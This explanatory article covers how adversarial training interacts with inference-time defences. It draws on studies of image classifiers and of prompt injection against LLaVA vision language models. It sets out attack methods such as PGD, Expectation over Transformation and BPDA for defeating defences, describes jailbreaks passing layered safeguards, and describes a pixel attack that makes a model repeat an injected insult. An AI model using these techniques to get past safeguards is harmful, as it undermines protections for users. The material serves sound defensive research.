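# How a base model's robustness affects defences applied at inference time

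## Base models, attacks and defences applied at inference time

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep working correctly on inputs deliberately built to make it fail. Developers can improve it by changing how they train the model, so that the model itself resists attacks. They can also leave the trained model unchanged and protect it during *inference*, when it runs on new inputs. Such an *inference-time defence* might be a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, a filter that cleans an image before the classifier receives it, or an instruction to disregard text from an untrusted source.

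Hardening a model slows its training because each training step then includes an attack, while a runtime defence adds computation to every query. Since both add expense, a developer deciding whether to use one or both needs to know whether their benefits add up. A filter that helps a fragile classifier may add little to a robust one, but an instruction that a fragile model cannot follow under attack may work well once the model is more robust.

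The *base model* is the trained model without any runtime defence, and its *base robustness* is how well it withstands a specified attack. Robustness is always relative to an attack, so a model that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail on a rotated photograph.

### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is one designed to make a system err. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used a photograph of a panda and an image classifier called GoogLeNet. The researchers worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. This is the smallest step in an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's number scale. A person notices no difference, but the classifier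 labels the altered photograph a gibbon (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes suffice. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score moves by 7. They hypothesise that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

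The limit $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. For images the usual rule is $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the attacked version, and the norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. A budget of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on values from 0 to 1, and papers use both forms. Some papers use the $\ell_2$ norm instead, which limits the overall size of the change and so allows a few pixels to change a lot. Budgets under different norms are not comparable.

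The size of the changes an attacker can make to an image has to be limited. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker who can change every pixel by half the full range can turn any image solid grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. They acknowledge that small pixel changes represent only a narrow set of real threats, but argue that they are still worth studying because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker.

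Text has no equally natural measure of size, because nothing in it corresponds to changing a pixel slightly. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested language models with a set-up that restricts where the attacker may write. As *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up, the prompt tells the model to ignore whatever is between an opening and a closing tag. The attacker adds tokens (the word fragments in which the model processes text) between those tags, and succeeds if the model outputs a string the attacker has chosen.

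Two scores summarise such tests. *Robust accuracy* is the share of attacked inputs that the model still answers correctly, and *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. They need not sum to 100%, because a model can give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted, such as "teapot" instead of "gibbon". The attacker's goal also affects how serious an error is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) chose random target classes for their tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because mislabelling a German shepherd as a Doberman is a minor error.

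### Adversarial training

The main way to raise base robustness is adversarial training: attack the training inputs, and teach the model to answer the attacked versions correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum. For a training set of $N$ examples and a per-pixel budget, it comes to this:

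$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_j+\delta_j,\, y_j)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_j$ for the $j$-th training input, and $y_j$ for its correct label. The attacker's change to that input, $\delta_j$, can alter each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The goal is to find the parameters that minimise the average loss over the data when each input is given the permitted change that increases its loss most. Ordinary training is the same problem with every $\delta_j$ fixed at zero.

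In practice, the developer alternates between attacking the current model on a batch of training examples and taking a normal training step to lower the loss on the attacked versions, which replace the originals. Because every change to the parameters brings a new worst case, it is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss. To argue that it does, Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which says that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case inputs gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. They concede that neural networks do not meet the theorem's exact conditions and that their attacks find only approximate maxima. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a milder method, which gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary inputs and the loss on inputs attacked in a single step.

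If adversarial training found the worst permitted change to every input and brought the loss on it close to zero, no permitted change could fool the model. This guarantee would not cover changes that exceed the budget. It also depends on the strength of the training attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a model will not resist strong attacks if the attack used in its training often failed to find adversarial examples. This matters particularly for combined systems, because a developer who trains a model with a runtime defence already in place needs a training attack that works against both.

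### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training computes how the loss changes as the parameters change. PGD holds the parameters still and computes how the loss changes as the input changes. For a per-pixel budget it runs like this:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
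3. Move each value up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$, whichever direction increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range of pixel values. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is $x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(\theta, x_i, y))\big)$.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with the value 100 could therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 97 and brightening it raises the loss at every step. The first five steps move it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays after the seventh. The panda attack is a one-step version of this method with no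 random start. Taking several steps helps because the gradient changes as the image changes, so the direction that looked best at first may soon stop being the best. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer flips the sign of each step to lower the loss for that answer.

PGD searches for adversarial examples and can miss ones that exist, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

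### What the defences do to an input

Some defences use a detector to score how much an input looks like an attack, and reject the input if the score is above a threshold. Filters that screen a language model's prompts and replies also belong in this group. These defences also reject some legitimate inputs, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how accuracy on ordinary data falls as the threshold tightens. A detector can in principle work independently of the base model, though some use the base model's internal signals.

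*Purification* tries to remove the attacker's changes from an input $x$ before the model classifies it. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ the purifier, the defended system computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is designed to leave ordinary images nearly unchanged. The purifier can be a simple denoiser or a generative model of natural images. The base model still has to be robust to any changes the purifier fails to remove.

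A developer can also add different random noise to each of several copies of the input, run the model on each, and average the answers or take a vote. The noise is meant to disrupt an attacker's carefully tuned change in most copies while preserving the real content. This requires a base model that can still recognise a noisy picture.

Other methods adapt the model to each input by changing its parameters, its activations (the signals passing between layers), or the statistics used to rescale those signals. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) classify both model adaptation and purification by optimisation as adaptive test-time defences, in contrast to static defences, whose inputs and parameters stay fixed at inference. Many adaptive defences run gradient descent for every query, and several use an auxiliary network,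 randomness, or both. The term "adaptive" also describes a class of attacks, whether or not the defence they target adapts.

Language models, and vision language models that take images along with text, can also be defended by telling them what to do about an attack and giving them time to reason. McDonald and colleagues use the term *security specification* for a directive to resist the attacker's contribution to the input. The instruction about the tags is explicit. A specification can also be implicit, as when training has taught a model to classify images without reacting to small perturbations. Zaremba and colleagues let reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, spend more computation on those steps. They did not tailor the extra computation to the form of the attack, and they did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

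### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A *black-box* attacker has less information, perhaps only the answers to a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a designer may keep a replaceable key secret but should not rely on hiding the method. Random numbers newly drawn for each query count as such a key.

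A *transfer attack* is built against one model and then used on another model, or on a defended version of the same one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives the strict form, in which the attacker does not adapt to the target at all. An *adaptive attack* targets the whole defended system and uses knowledge of the defence. Full knowledge of a defence does not make an attack adaptive, because an attacker can know every parameter of a purifier and still run a standard attack that ignores it.

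The distinction decides what a robustness figure means. Suppose a tester computes perturbations against a bare classifier, then puts a denoiser in front and feeds it the same images. The denoiser wipes out most of the perturbations and accuracy recovers. But the tester has shown only that the old perturbations no longer work. Other changes within the same budget may pass through the denoiser intact, or may even depend on it to do their damage, and nobody has looked for them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, single out exactly this practice and give the gap a name:

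$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

In their notation, $f$ is the attack rather than the classifier, $L(\theta)$ is the true worst-case loss within the budget, and $\hat{L}(\theta,f)$ is the loss the attack causes. A defence can score well because $L$ is low, which is real protection, or because obscurity is high, meaning only that the attack missed inputs that cause higher loss. The equivalent shortcut for language models is to replay a fixed collection of known attack prompts, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises as a common practice in current evaluations.

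Gradient attacks must be modified to work on many runtime defences. Against a randomised defence, the attacker samples the randomness several times, computes the gradient for each draw and follows the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$, where $f_{r_i}$ is the defended model under the draw $r_i$. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this technique, called Expectation over Transformation. The attacker must know the distribution of the randomness but not which draw the defender will make.

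Attackers can use a method that Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation when a component has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real component in the forward pass and replaces it with a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass. If the component is a denoiser that leaves ordinary images nearly unchanged, the replacement can be the identity function. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the denoised image and applies it to the original image.

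Neither tool fully automates attacks on these defences. Croce and colleagues note that the identity substitute can be a poor approximation when a defence runs for many iterations, that gradients through a long optimisation may vanish or explode, and that averaging over randomness multiplies an already large amount of computation. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. A base model is usually much easier to attack properly than the same model with a runtime defence around it, and anyone who carelessly compares results with and without the defence will mistake that difference for robustness added by the defence.

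### Compounding, substitution and interference

The gain from a defence is the base model's robustness with the defence minus its robustness without it, and this gain may change as the base model gets stronger. According to Tramèr and colleagues, many papers claim that combining their defence with adversarial training works better than either alone. Even if that is true, the defence could add less robustness to a stronger base model than to a weaker one.

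*Compounding* means that the defence adds more protection to a more robust base model, measured on a stated scale and against equally strong attacks. McDonald and colleagues give a reason to expect compounding for security specifications. Attacked inputs are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the model's training data, and a model often cannot follow instructions on such inputs. When it cannot, telling it to ignore the attacker does not help, however long it reasons. They argue that a model whose training included attacked data can still represent the input well enough to follow the instruction.

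*Substitution* means that the defence adds less to a more robust base model because both provide the same benefit. A purifier that removes small perturbations would be largely redundant in front of a classifier that is already robust to them. Plain addition falls between compounding and substitution, with the defence adding the same gain to any base model.

*Interference* means that the base model is less robust with the defence than without it. A purifier might blur details that a hardened classifier relies on, or introduce artefacts unlike anything in the classifier's adversarial training. It might also give a white-box attacker another component to exploit, since an input that the classifier would label correctly on its own could be misclassified after purification.

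## How to tell compounding from simpler explanations

To show that a defence helps robust models more than weak ones, a tester has to measure its gain on both, by attacking a weak base model and a robust one, each with and without the defence. If the tester never attacks the robust model without the defence, a high score for the combined system might be due entirely to adversarial training. Without the weak model's results, the tester can show that the defence helps the robust model, but not that it helps robust models more.

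The attacker has to work equally hard in all four cells and adapt to whatever is in each, with the same budget, goal and knowledge. Effort is harder to hold equal than the other conditions. An attack that averages its gradient over 20 random draws does 20 times the computation at each step, so matching the number of steps gives a different comparison from matching the computation. A tester can avoid choosing between them by running every attack until more steps, restarts and draws stop raising its success rate.

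### Points, ratios and odds

Even with perfect measurements, a tester must choose a scale before deciding whether a defence and a model's robustness compound. For example, a hypothetical filter might cut attack success from 80% to 40% on a weak model and from 20% to 10% on a robust one. The odds of an attack succeeding are its successes divided by its failures, so a success rate of 80% gives odds of 4 and a rate of 40% gives odds of 2/3.

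| Base model | Without filter | With filter | Fall in points | Success divided by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Robust | 20% | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |

The filter helps the robust model less when its effect is measured in percentage points or odds, so on those measures this is substitution. The filter's effect measured as a ratio is the same whichever base model is used.

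The drop in percentage points measures how much harm the filter prevents. A company that expects 1,000 attacks on each model and can afford one filter should put it on the weak model, where it stops 400 successful attacks instead of 100. The ratio shows whether the filter still works behind a robust model, and here it does, stopping half of the attacks that would have succeeded. The ratio also measures how much more effort an attack takes. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success doubles on both models, from 1.25 to 2.5 on the weak model and from 5 to 10 on the robust one. But a tester who subtracts those averages finds that the robust model gained more, 5 extra attempts against 1.25, and could report compounding from the same four success rates.

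Odds are harder to translate into harm, but the odds factor is the same size whether the tester counts successes or failures. Ratios can differ depending on which is counted. Suppose every failed attack leaves a correct answer, and robust accuracy rises from 20% to 60% on the weak model and from 80% to 90% on the robust one. Attack success halves on both models, but accuracy triples on the weak model and grows by an eighth on the robust one. Odds are therefore useful for comparing models with very different starting accuracy, or papers that report different scores.

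If a defence has no effect on the weak model and clearly helps the robust one, the result is compounding whether the effect is measured in percentage points, ratios or odds.

### What independent layers would do

An attack on a filtered model has to get past the filter and also fool the model. Let $b$ be the share of attacks that would fool the base model alone, and $m$ the filter's miss rate, the share of attacks it lets through. Out of 1,000 attacks, $1000b$ would fool the model. If the filter's misses have nothing to do with which attacks those are, it lets through a fraction $m$ of them, and the joint success rate is

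$$s = b\,m.$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form of the rule for several layers, in which their miss rates multiply. The invented filter fits the rule exactly, with $m = 0.5$ on both models. Its gain in points is $b - bm = b(1-m)$, which shrinks in proportion to $b$. An independent filter will therefore always look like substitution in points, however well it works. On the ratio scale it is neutral, so a tester can infer from unequal ratios that the two layers interact.

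Independence usually fails because attacks differ in quality. Let attack $i$ have probability $b_i$ of fooling the model and $m_i$ of passing the filter, and suppose that the two outcomes are independent for any single attack. Averaged over all attacks,

$$s = \bar b\,\bar m + \mathrm{Cov}(b_i, m_i).$$

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are good at fooling the model are also good at passing the filter. Suppose half of the attacks have a 90% chance of beating each layer and the other half have a 10% chance. Each layer then fails half of the time, and the product rule predicts that 25% of attacks will beat both. The true figure is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%.

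Layered safeguards for language models show the same kind of shortfall. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce content it should refuse. The study estimated the failure rates of the full stack by combining those of the individual safeguards, then compared the estimates with measurements of the stack. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than estimated. The stack's false refusal rate was also higher than estimated, at 0.83 rather than 0.60.

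Safeguards can fail on the same behaviours without sharing a flaw. Two separate runs of one attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.620 in the harmful behaviours they elicited. The study could not show a higher correlation for any pair of safeguards. Controlling for how hard each behaviour was to elicit in the first place removed 71% of the association among pairs without guard models. Much of the correlation therefore seems to arise because some requests are easier for an attacker than others.

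*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, considers a shared mechanism instead, in which an attack that evades a classifier of the user's intent could also evade other layers that rely on the text's meaning. The predicted attack success rate rises with the assumed correlation between layers, but the calculations use bypass rates estimated from earlier literature, not measured on the system.

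The four-cell comparison depends on the filter's miss rate among attacks that beat each base model. Failures are correlated when the attacks that beat the robust model also tend to get past the filter, and this shifts the result towards substitution. For example, if only the most skilful 20% of attacks beat the robust model and the filter misses 80% of those, the filter reduces attack success from 20% to just 16% on the robust model, compared with 80% to 40% on the weak one.

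A robust base model could also have the opposite effect, by forcing the attacker to make changes that are easier to notice. McDonald and colleagues used PGD to make vision language models call a football a cube. Noise that left the ball round was enough to fool the model with no adversarial training, but the attack on the most robust model had to make the ball look cuboid. Suppose a filter caught 80% of these visible changes and half of the attacks on a less robust model. Attack success would fall from 20% to 4% on the robust model and from 80% to 40% on the other. The filter's effect would be larger on the robust model as a ratio (a factor of 5 against 2), which indicates compounding, but smaller in percentage points (16 against 40), which indicates substitution. In odds, the effect would be the same for both models, a factor of 6.

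The experiment had no filter, so this remains a conjecture. It could be wrong because a detector may miss a change that is obvious to a person. For example, a detector that looks for unnatural noise might be more likely to let through a convincingly drawn cube than a speckled ball.

### Rival explanations and their controls

**Ceilings and floors.** A model that starts at 20% attack success cannot improve by more than 20 points, so the robust model in the invented example could never have matched the weak model's 40-point gain. In McDonald and colleagues' main experiment with a budget of 16/255, PGD could not beat the most robust model within 100 steps even without a defensive instruction, so an instruction had no room to show a benefit. A ceiling on the weak model can create the opposite error, making defences appear to compound when they don't. If the attack is so strong that it always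 beats the weak model, a defence that makes the attacker's work much harder still registers no gain. Testers can control for both problems by repeating all four tests over a range of budgets and comparing the gains where no success rate is near 0% or 100%. They can also lower the attack budget for the weak model until both models start from the same success rate, but the models then face different attacks.

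An attack transferred from the bare model ignores the defence, so it may show a gain that disappears under an adaptive attack. There is no reason to expect a weak attack to inflate the gains on the standard and robust base models equally, so the error may not cancel when the gains are compared. Even a published adaptive evaluation may be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many defences whose designers had reported a benefit from combining them with adversarial training proved less robust than adversarial training alone, which is interference. A useful check is to run several attacks on each combination of base model and defence, including the attack that worked best on the undefended model, and score each input by the worst outcome.

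Some defences make a model better at its task whether or not anyone attacks it. McDonald and colleagues controlled for this by testing chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model describes an image before classifying it, on clean and attacked versions of the same 200 images. With this prompting, the accuracy of Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, the most heavily adversarially trained model, rose from 62.0% to 73.0% on attacked images and from 62.0% to 72.5% on clean ones. The attack had not lowered this model's accuracy before the reasoning was added, so the 11-point gain cannot be a recovery from the attack's effects. LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, gained 12.5 points on clean images and 6.5 on attacked ones. This suggests that the robust model kept the ordinary benefit of reasoning under attack, while the weak one lost about half of it. Keeping that benefit is a real advantage, but it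 is different from reasoning that resists attacks. The two would be easier to separate if the test included only images that both models classify correctly when clean, with and without reasoning.

**The base models may differ in other ways.** Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had adversarial training at two stages, first when its image encoder learned from web-scale data and again when the whole model learned to follow instructions about images. A gain that appears only in this model might come from the data or the extra training. A clean control would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same examples for the same number of steps, attacking the examples for only one copy. McDonald and colleagues came close to this when they hardened the image encoder of a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, and compared the resulting model with the original. They also checked whether size could explain the pattern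 by testing two much larger models without adversarial training. On attacked images, chain of thought improved the 72-billion-parameter model by 5 points and the 90-billion-parameter model by half a point, and neither gain passed their significance threshold. Those models chose among 1,000 labels and the smaller ones among 30, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

**Extra tokens or computation.** A defensive instruction makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt might disturb an attack whatever it says. McDonald and colleagues replaced the defensive sentences with random tokens and counted the PGD steps an attack needed at a budget of 64/255. On the robust model, the count rose from 15.5 to between 18 and 37.5, with no steady trend as the amount of random text changed. On the two less robust models, it stayed roughly flat or fell slightly. The researchers conclude that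 meaningful text helps far more, and their averages over more images support that. But the random-token test used one image and two runs per setting, and the random text also helped the robust model most, so extra tokens may account for some of the compounding. A tester therefore needs to run the random-token test on both base models, which makes six conditions instead of four, and should credit the defence only with the compounding that random tokens do not reproduce.

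### Testing the interaction itself

A defence's gain can be statistically significant on the robust model and non-significant on the weak one even when the two gains are almost equal. This pattern therefore does not establish compounding, though it is commonly used to argue for it. The gain on the weak model may be small, or the test may have been too imprecise to detect it.

For example, McDonald and colleagues tested separately for each model whether chain-of-thought changed more images from wrong to right than from right to wrong, with a significance threshold of 0.01. On attacked images, the result was significant for Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 (p = 0.0045) but not for LLaVA-v1.5 (p = 0.042). Both results would have been significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05. McDonald and colleagues report no test of whether the two models' gains differ.

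The gains were 11 and 6.5 points, a difference of 4.5 points, or 9 images out of 200. The published p-values imply standard errors of roughly 4 points for the first gain and 3 for the second. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$ points, which is larger than the difference itself. Both models were tested on the same images, which could make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the two gains would have to be very strongly correlated for 4.5 points to be significant. So this comparison alone is weak evidence that reasoning helps the robust model more.

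A direct test puts all four cells into one model. On the odds scale, with $p$ as the probability that an attack succeeds, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 D + \beta_3 RD,$$

where $R$ is 1 for the robust base and 0 for the weak one, and $D$ is 1 when the defence is on. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the interaction. A negative value means that the defence cuts the odds by a larger factor on the robust model, and a confidence interval that excludes zero supports compounding. In the invented example $\beta_3 = \log(6/2.25) \approx 0.98$, which is substitution. For gains in points, the tester can run the same inputs through all four cells, compute the difference between the gains, and repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the inputs to see how much it varies.

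Comparing two gains takes more data than testing one. If the gains are independent and equally noisy, their difference has twice the variance of either, so it needs twice as many inputs for the same precision. With only one robust model, more inputs can show only that this particular model benefits more. Attributing the larger benefit to robustness takes several training runs at each level of robustness.

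### Predicting conflicts between defences

Running all of these tests takes a lot of resources, so some researchers try to use the designs of two defences to predict whether they will work together. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, surveyed defences against risks including adversarial inputs, poisoned training data, model theft, privacy leaks and unfairness. They found that a later defence can conflict with an earlier one by overriding its changes or by removing a weakness it relies on. For example, an owner can watermark a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces a fixed response. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors, so it also removes the watermark.

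Def\Con uses a short series of questions to predict whether two defences will conflict. The first is whether they act at the same stage (before, during or after training). If they do, the method predicts a conflict when the second defence changes the whole model or dataset, and compatibility when it changes only some records or nothing. If the stages differ, the next questions are whether the first defence uses a risk, such as a backdoor, and whether the second protects against that risk. The method predicts a conflict if both answers are yes.

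Duddu and colleagues checked the method's predictions against eight combinations from earlier papers and got seven right. They then ran 30 new combinations on two image datasets and got 27 right. The method correctly classified all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 81%. Tuning the defences resolved one of the missed conflicts and raised the balanced accuracy to 86%. A simpler rule, which accepts any two defences at different stages and rejects any two at the same stage, had a balanced accuracy of 36%.

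Def\Con is of limited help with this question. Its tests left out pairs of defences with the same objective. They also left out input purification and detection, because earlier work had found these not robust. The method predicts whether two defences align or conflict, but not how large the effect is. Its definition of alignment includes the case where one defence already provides what the other would, which is substitution. Because adversarial training does not use a risk, the method's questions always return "compatible" when a developer adds a defence after it.

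One of the missed conflicts was of this kind. Duddu and colleagues pruned adversarially trained classifiers, removing some parameters to weaken any backdoors. Pruning is a one-off change to the trained model, not a runtime defence, but it cut the classifiers' robust accuracy from 76.59% to 46.00% on pictures of clothing and from 37.38% to zero on faces. No setting they tried removed the conflict. They suspect that the parameters that memorise poisoned data overlap with those that resist adversarial inputs. Accuracy on ordinary faces rose from 73.38% to 80.28%, the same as for a model with no defence, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought pruning had improved the model.

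## Defensive instructions in vision language models with different adversarial training

Developers can easily add a defensive instruction to a vision language model by lengthening the prompt. McDonald and colleagues tested whether such instructions protect a model more if it has had more adversarial training. They attacked three related models with and without the instruction, and the attacker could compute gradients with the instruction in place. The instruction helped the most robust model far more than the other two. There is much weaker evidence that it helps a moderately robust model more than one with no adversarial training.

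### The hypothesis and its mechanism

In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that computation spent while a model runs protects it more when its training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. They proposed it to explain why longer reasoning helped the models of Zaremba and colleagues resist many text attacks but helped much less against attacked images. McDonald and colleagues count both longer prompts and longer reasoning as "inference compute", but their white-box experiments lengthen only the prompt.

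The argument is that a security specification, such as an instruction to ignore any text in an image, should lower the probability the model assigns to the attacker's answer. Extra computation can help the model satisfy the specification, but only if the model can still follow instructions on attacked inputs.

McDonald and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that adversarial training can preserve this ability. In that work, adversarial training raised performance on attacked visual reasoning questions from 0% to about 60%. Those were ordinary questions, so the result shows that an adversarially trained model can still do its task under attack, but not that it will obey a defensive instruction.

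Hardened models have not seen defensive instructions in training either. McDonald and colleagues suggest that these models can follow such instructions through *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a model has learned to describe attacked photographs and, from other prompts, to leave things out of a description when asked. It could then leave out the text in an attacked photograph without having been trained on that combination.

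If this is right, an instruction should be able to help more against a fixed attack as adversarial training increases. A smaller attack budget should also make the instruction more useful to a less robust model, because the attacked images are then closer to those it trained on. The hypothesis is about training data, but McDonald and colleagues expect models that are robust for other reasons to benefit too. They leave that to future work.

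None of the experiments tests compositional generalisation directly. A direct test might train one model on attacked images and instructions separately, train another on both together, and compare how well each follows a new instruction under attack. The two predictions also fit a simpler explanation: an attacker has less control over how a robust model represents the image, so the wording of the prompt has more influence on the output.

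### Three versions of LLaVA

All three models share the LLaVA design, in which an image encoder converts a picture into lists of numbers and a language model processes these together with the prompt. The original LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training at any stage. Its encoder, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions.

FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had a hardened encoder instead, fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet photographs without their labels. The rest of the model had no adversarial training. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had the two stages of adversarial training described earlier, one for its encoder and one for the whole model.

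| Model | Part hardened | Training budget | Score on attacked VQAv2 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | None | 0.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Encoder | 2/255 | 23.0 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Encoder and whole model | 8/255 | 61.0 |

VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs. The attacks in the table had a budget of 4/255. The models ranked in the same order on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, with scores of 0.0, 9.1 and 32.4. The models therefore differ greatly in base robustness, but also in the training that produced it.

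### A prompt injection with a pre-filled answer

A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to override what the user asked for. McDonald and colleagues took a picture of baseball players and added a sentence that insults the user and refuses to answer. They then used PGD to change the pixels, within a budget of 16/255, to make the model repeat that sentence. Without the defence, they asked the model only to describe the image. For the defence, they added to the prompt that text in the image would not influence the model's answer and that it should describe only the non-text parts.

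The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, a technique called pre-filling. Their text correctly described the players' matching jerseys and caps, so the model could obey the instruction by stopping there. The attack succeeded if the model then produced the injected sentence.

The measure of robustness was the attacker's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the injected sentence. A higher loss means the attacker is further from success.

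| Model | Step 100, no instruction | Step 100, instruction | Difference | Ratio | Step 300, no instruction | Step 300, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.4 | 2.9 | −3.5 | 0.45 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 7.5 | 9.3 | +1.8 | 1.24 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 13.5 | 21.2 | +7.7 | 1.57 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

At step 100, the gain rises with base robustness whether measured as a difference or a ratio. Differences are easier to interpret because the loss is a logarithm. If the loss covers the whole sentence, an increase of 7.7 makes the sentence about 2,200 times less likely, and an increase of 1.8 makes it about 6 times less likely. LLaVA's drop of 3.5 makes it 33 times more likely. If the loss is an average over tokens, these factors apply to a typical token.

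LLaVA's result is an example of interference because the instruction made the model easier to attack. McDonald and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the attack. A strong attack could explain why the instruction failed to help, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. Perhaps mentioning the text in the image made the model more likely to repeat it, though the experiment cannot show whether this happened.

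By step 300, FARE-LLaVA's gain had almost disappeared, with the instruction adding only 0.2 to the loss, while Delta2-LLaVA's gain had grown slightly, to 8.7. But the attack failed on both models even without the instruction, so the instruction only made it fail by a wider margin.

The experiment used one image and one target sentence, with two runs per setting. Delta2-LLaVA's two runs gave almost identical losses, so chance variation between runs does not explain its large gain, but something particular to this image might. The step size of 0.1 may also have weakened the attack, since it is larger than the whole budget of 0.063 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Smaller steps might reach lower losses, and the reduction could differ between models.

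The instruction also had little effect on any of the models when they had to write the description themselves, without a pre-filled answer. McDonald and colleagues think that a correct pre-filled description makes the model more likely to stop, because stopping satisfies both the request and the instruction, and that this makes the attacker's sentence less likely. They add that the small effect without pre-filling may be unsurprising, because the attack combined a prompt injection with white-box changes to the pixels. A developer could not deploy the pre-filled version as a defence, because anyone who could supply a correct description of every image would not need the model to write one.

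To check their explanation, McDonald and colleagues replaced the description with the same number of random tokens. The instruction should then lose its effect, since stopping after nonsense satisfies nobody. Here is how much it changed the attacker's loss in each case:

| Model | Correct description, step 100 | Random tokens, step 100 | Correct description, step 300 | Random tokens, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
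| LLaVA | −3.5 | −2.8 | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | +1.8 | +1.9 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | +7.7 | +1.1 | +8.7 | +1.0 |

The random-token control supports the hypothesis for Delta2-LLaVA but not for FARE-LLaVA. Most of Delta2-LLaVA's gain disappeared with random tokens, so it came from the combination of the instruction and the description. For FARE-LLaVA, the instruction helped just as much with random tokens at step 100 and more at step 300, so its small gain seems to have another cause. With random tokens, FARE-LLaVA also gained slightly more than Delta2-LLaVA, so the compounding between those two models depends entirely on the correct description.

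### Repeating a correct description

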